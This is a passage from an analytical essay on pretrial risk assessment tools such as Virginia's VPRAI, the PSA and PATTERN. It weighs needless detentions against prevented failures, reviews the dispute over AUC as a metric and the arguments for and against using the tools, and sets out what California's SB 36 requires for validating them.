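Suppose the top level of Virginia's original five-level tool had meant "detain". The 2016 data show what this would mean for every 1,000 defendants:

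| Whom the court detains | Number detained | Would have failed | Would not have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top risk level | 232 | 57 | 175 |
| The same number at random | 232 | 35 | 197 |

Using the tool instead of a lottery catches 22 more people who would fail and jails 22 fewer who would not. It still misses 95 of the 152 people who fail, and three quarters of the people it flags would not have failed.

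These figures cover only defendants who were released under supervision, and "failed" includes technical violations. The figures apply to a court that starts jailing people it used to supervise. They don't show what would happen if the court applied the same rule to every defendant.

### The cost threshold

Let C_FP be the cost of a needless detention and C_FN the cost of a failure that detention would have prevented. If a defendant has a probability p of failing, release has an expected cost of p × C_FN and detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Detention is the cheaper choice only when:

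p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 20% if a failure is four times as bad as a needless detention.

At Virginia's top risk level, p is 24.5%. Detaining people at that level is justified only if preventing one failure is worth more than 175 ÷ 57, or about 3.1, needless detentions. If people were flagged at random, preventing one failure would have to be worth more than about 5.6. The tool therefore reduces the number of needless detentions per failure prevented, but a court cannot determine from any statistic whether 3.1 is acceptable.

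The number of needless detentions for each failure prevented depends on what counts as a failure. At the top level of the revised tool, 37.1% of people failed in some way, so detaining everyone at that level would mean 1.7 needless detentions for each failure prevented. Only 14.2% had a new arrest, so if only arrests count, the number rises to about six.

The formula also counts no harm from jailing someone who would have failed, although that person may lose a job or a home too. If detention does the same harm, D, to everyone jailed, and a failure does harm F, the threshold becomes D ÷ F. Detaining everyone at the original tool's top level is then justified only if one failure does more than 232 ÷ 57, or about 4.1, times as much harm as one detention. If detention does more harm than the failure it prevents, D ÷ F is greater than 1 and no level of risk justifies detention.

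### Who chooses the trade-off

With a score, a court can settle on its own exchange rate and find the matching cutoff. Going back to the first formula, the five Virginia levels give these choices:

| Needless detentions that one prevented failure is worth | Whom to detain |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3.1 | Nobody |
| 3.1 to 4.5 | High |
| 4.5 to 6.4 | Above average and up |
| 6.4 to 10.8 | Average and up |
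| 10.8 to 20.6 | Below average and up |
| More than 20.6 | Everyone |

Two judges who disagree about the right exchange rate can use the same score. A recommendation has an exchange rate built in, and the Praxis has more than one. It recommends detaining a man with a firearm charge at level 3, where 14.9% of people fail, which makes sense only if preventing his failure is worth at least 5.7 needless detentions. It recommends releasing a man charged with theft at level 5, where 29.3% fail, which makes sense only if preventing his failure is worth no more than 2.4. (Both figures assume that people with these charges fail at the average rate for their level.)

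The difference may be defensible, since a failure by the first man might be more dangerous. But a judge who reads only "detain" or "release" can't see that someone has already made this choice, and can't change it.

### The dispute over the AUC

The AUC does not reflect how a court weighs wrongly detaining someone against wrongly releasing someone. This is the main criticism in *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), which argues that agencies pick the model with the highest AUC first and then set the cutoff as if it were a technical detail, even though the cutoff determines who goes to jail.

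In one of their examples, two scores rank the same ten people, five of whom are real positives. The first score has an AUC of 0.88 and the second 0.84, but with the best cutoff for each, the first classifies eight people correctly and the second nine. In bail terms, the first score can identify three of the five failures without flagging anyone wrongly, while the second can identify only one. To identify all five, the first must flag two people wrongly and the second only one. A court that most wants to avoid needless detention should choose the first score, but a court determined to prevent every failure should choose the second, despite its lower AUC.

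The main real-world example is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to estimate whether federal prisoners will be rearrested after release. A 2019 report called it "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUC was about 15% higher than their average. The department has since acknowledged that the AUC is less useful for judging a tool as used in practice. It has also moved PATTERN's cutoffs several times, partly to reduce racial disparities. Those changes affect prisoners' chances of earlier release but cannot affect the AUC.

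Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also explain how to find the exchange rate behind a cutoff from the slope of the ROC curve, but their printed formula swaps the numbers of people who do and do not fail. The correct version is:

slope = (number who do not fail × C_FP) ÷ (number who fail × C_FN)

The first segment of Virginia's curve has a slope of 1.82, which gives 3.1 needless detentions per prevented failure, as before.

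Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, reply that most of these complaints apply to any metric used on its own. They also object to treating accuracy as the gold standard. They defend the AUC because it measures ranking without depending on one cutoff, which is useful when the cutoff is undecided or likely to change, or when an agency uses several cutoffs for different levels of help. They agree with the critics that no single value, such as 0.7, is good enough everywhere.

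They go too far in saying that AUCs from different datasets can be safely compared, because the AUC also depends on whom judges release.

When only some cutoffs matter, Baker and colleagues suggest a partial AUC, which covers only the part of the curve for those cutoffs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) objects that partial areas have no clear meaning for a decision. It favors matching the metric to the decision, for example with net benefit, which is the number of failures prevented minus the number of needless detentions, with the detentions converted into an equivalent number of failures. If one failure counts as much as four needless detentions, detaining defendants at Virginia's top level has a net benefit of 57 − 175 ÷ 4, or about 13 per 1,000 defendants. Extending detention to the "above average" level lowers this to 8, random flagging gives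 −14, and releasing everyone gives zero. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of these exchange rates, so people who disagree about the rate can use the same graph.

The AUC is a reasonable way to compare scores before anyone has chosen a cutoff, but that defense doesn't extend to a release-or-detain recommendation.

### The case against using the tools

The best-known case against the tools is *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), by the Pretrial Justice Institute, which once promoted them. The paper's first argument is that the tools predict the wrong things. The legal concerns are flight and danger, but only 3% of people released on felony charges miss court and are still missing a year later. More than nine in ten people with the PSA's violence flag are not arrested for a violent offense before trial. Yet in a 2019 survey, 73% of counties with a tool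 said they used it to decide whether to release or detain.

Its second argument is that a tool can predict arrests well and still pass on racial inequality, because the arrests, convictions and unemployment it uses as inputs all partly reflect unequal treatment. The institute cites a study of 175,000 people arrested in New York City. Among those with no new arrest, a hypothetical tool would have flagged 23% of Black defendants, 17% of Hispanic defendants and 10% of white defendants.

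Serious new crimes are even rarer. In a study of more than 15,000 felony defendants in New Mexico, 15 faced a new first-degree felony charge (NM Political Report, *New study shows small amount of defendants charged with second crime*). *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), which uses a dataset of similar size from the same state and years, points out that many studies count petty misdemeanors and high-level felonies together as "rearrest".

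Low failure rates among "high risk" people are a strong argument against jailing them but a weaker one against the tool, because a court that jailed the same number of people at random would jail a group with an even lower failure rate.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* makes the strongest recent case that the tools aren't accurate enough, because it shows how far they fall short. The likelihood ratio is the TPR divided by the FPR. Multiplying it by the odds of failure in the whole group gives the odds that a flagged person will fail. If 3% of people are arrested for violence, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half the people it flags to be arrested for violence. The paper puts current tools between 2 and 6, and the results for the PSA's violence flag in New Mexico and Illinois imply only 1.9 to 2.6. Rescaling the scores can't help, because it leaves everyone in the same order.

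At a ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, the flag is right about one time in nine. A court would therefore have to jail about nine flagged people to prevent one violent offense, assuming jail prevents it. The paper proposes printing this figure on the report the judge reads.

It also uses a simplified model to show how heavy policing can make flags less reliable. Two groups commit violent offenses at the same rate, but each risk factor appears in the records of 15% of harmless people in one group and 35% in the other. With the same cutoff, 64% of flags are correct in the first group and 11% in the second. The size of the gap depends on the numbers chosen for the example, but a gap in the same direction is plausible for any tool that adds up police and court records.

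The paper's weak point is its 50% benchmark, which it takes from the legal standard "more likely than not." It also notes that federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of danger, which federal judges in one survey put at about 75%. But a standard of proof sets how sure a court must be of its finding, and the finding may be that a defendant poses a serious risk, so a court can be quite sure that the risk is 11%. If a court should detain whenever the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm, detention at 11% is justified when preventing one violent crime is worth more than about eight needless detentions. A 50% threshold is right only if one violent crime and one needless detention count equally.

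So the argument depends on how bad people think jail is compared with crime. The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail* describes research that tried to measure this by asking people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime, and it reaches the conclusion in its title. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* also cites a cost-benefit analysis by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that puts the threshold well above 50%. If most people would rather suffer the crime than the jail stay, D is larger than F, and a better tool would not change the answer.

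### The case for using them

Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, give the fullest reply to the institute. They argue that the tools should be compared with unaided human judgment, since the law requires judges to assess risk with or without a tool, often in only a few minutes per case. Judges read the same biased records that the tools use, but nobody can inspect how a judge weighs them, and a biased formula is easier to fix than a biased judge. Desmarais and colleagues also cite decades of research in which statistical predictions beat human ones, and studies in which release rates rose when judges actually used the tools.

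The evidence comparing risk assessment tools with judges is less one-sided than they suggest. The Dane County judge made fewer errors than the PSA would have, though partly because the PSA was stricter. The Utah trial does support their point about release.

Other supporters compare the tools with money bail. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 36* (2019) states in its findings that the state's bail system jails thousands of people because they cannot pay and is not based on the risk of flight or danger. If the ability to pay is unrelated to risk, money bail is close to a lottery. In the Virginia example, with the same number of people in jail, money bail would prevent 35 failures and the tool would prevent 57.

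Money bail is not the only alternative. The Pretrial Justice Institute wants courts to detain very few people, hold proper hearings before doing so, and help everyone else get to court. Desmarais and colleagues agree with these goals and think the tools can help. Mayson endorsed the open letter on which they based their article, and she co-wrote the analysis that puts the threshold for detention above 50%. The two positions are compatible because a tool that is too weak to justify jail may still be good enough to support release. For example, only 4.6% of people at Virginia's lowest risk level failed in any way.

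The remaining disagreement is mostly about how judges will use a risk label. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* says that any tool should report the chance of success instead of failure. In Bernalillo County, for example, judges would then read that 91% of people with the violence flag had no new violent arrest. This leaves the prediction unchanged but makes it harder to mistake "high risk" for "probably violent".

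### What California's SB 36 requires

SB 36 applies to Virginia's tool, the VPRAI, as well as the PSA, because some California counties use each of them. The Judicial Council of California (2024) lists four counties that use the VPRAI or a variation of it, and eight that use the PSA.

The California Legislature required every pretrial agency that uses a tool to validate it by January 2021 and at least every three years after that. The agency must use the most recent local data or, if it has none, data from a similar place in California. To "validate" means to measure two things by scientifically accepted methods:

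- how accurately and reliably the tool assesses the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offense before the case ends
- any bias or disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity

The agency must also publish its validation studies, along with every item on the tool and its weight.

The law does not mention the AUC or set a minimum accuracy. An agency could therefore find that its tool is no better than chance, publish the result and still meet its duty to validate the tool.

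A result like Virginia's 0.496 would fail for other reasons. It combines missed court dates with new offenses and pools all defendants, and the records come from another state and end in 2019. It also gives no evidence of reliability, which usually means different officers giving the same person the same score.

A better single-point study could plausibly pass if the tool's only output were a yes or no. It would need to use recent local cases, report the true positive rate and false positive rate for each outcome, broken down by gender and race, and include a check on scoring.

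The law defines the risk tool separately from the "release conditions framework", the guidelines that turn risk into a recommendation such as the Praxis, and requires validation only of the tool. An agency can therefore validate its score without ever testing the recommendation that the judge reads, and a study of the recommendation alone would not validate the tool.

The Judicial Council's annual report closes part of this gap. It must describe each county's framework and state how often judges depart from the recommendation. It must also give appearance rates and new charges by risk level, which can't be calculated from a single operating point.

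### Tables to ask for

A court can ask for more than the law requires. It should ask for numbers of people as well as rates, so that it can calculate the AUC, the margins of error and the exchange rates itself. All the tables should come from cases that the developer did not use to build the tool.

1. Everyone assessed, sorted by recommendation and by whether the judge released them, with the number whose outcomes are known. For Prince William County, this table would have shown immediately that judges released only 36 of the 259 flagged people.
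2. The number of people who failed and did not fail at every score, with separate columns for missed court dates, new arrests, new violent arrests and technical violations. A court needs this table to choose its own cutoff.
3. The four-cell table for the recommendation, repeated for each outcome, next to the same table for a plain cutoff on the score that flags about as many people. From this the court can calculate how many people it would jail for each failure prevented.
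4. People and failures in every combination of risk level and type of charge, to show whether the charge rules improve on the score.
5. The recommendation against the judge's decision, with outcomes for the people released, to show how often judges override the advice and what happens when they release someone against it.
6. The supervision that people received at each risk level, because reminders and meetings may have prevented some of the failures that the tool predicted.
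7. The second and third tables again for each race, sex, courthouse and year, including the groups that are too small to support a conclusion.
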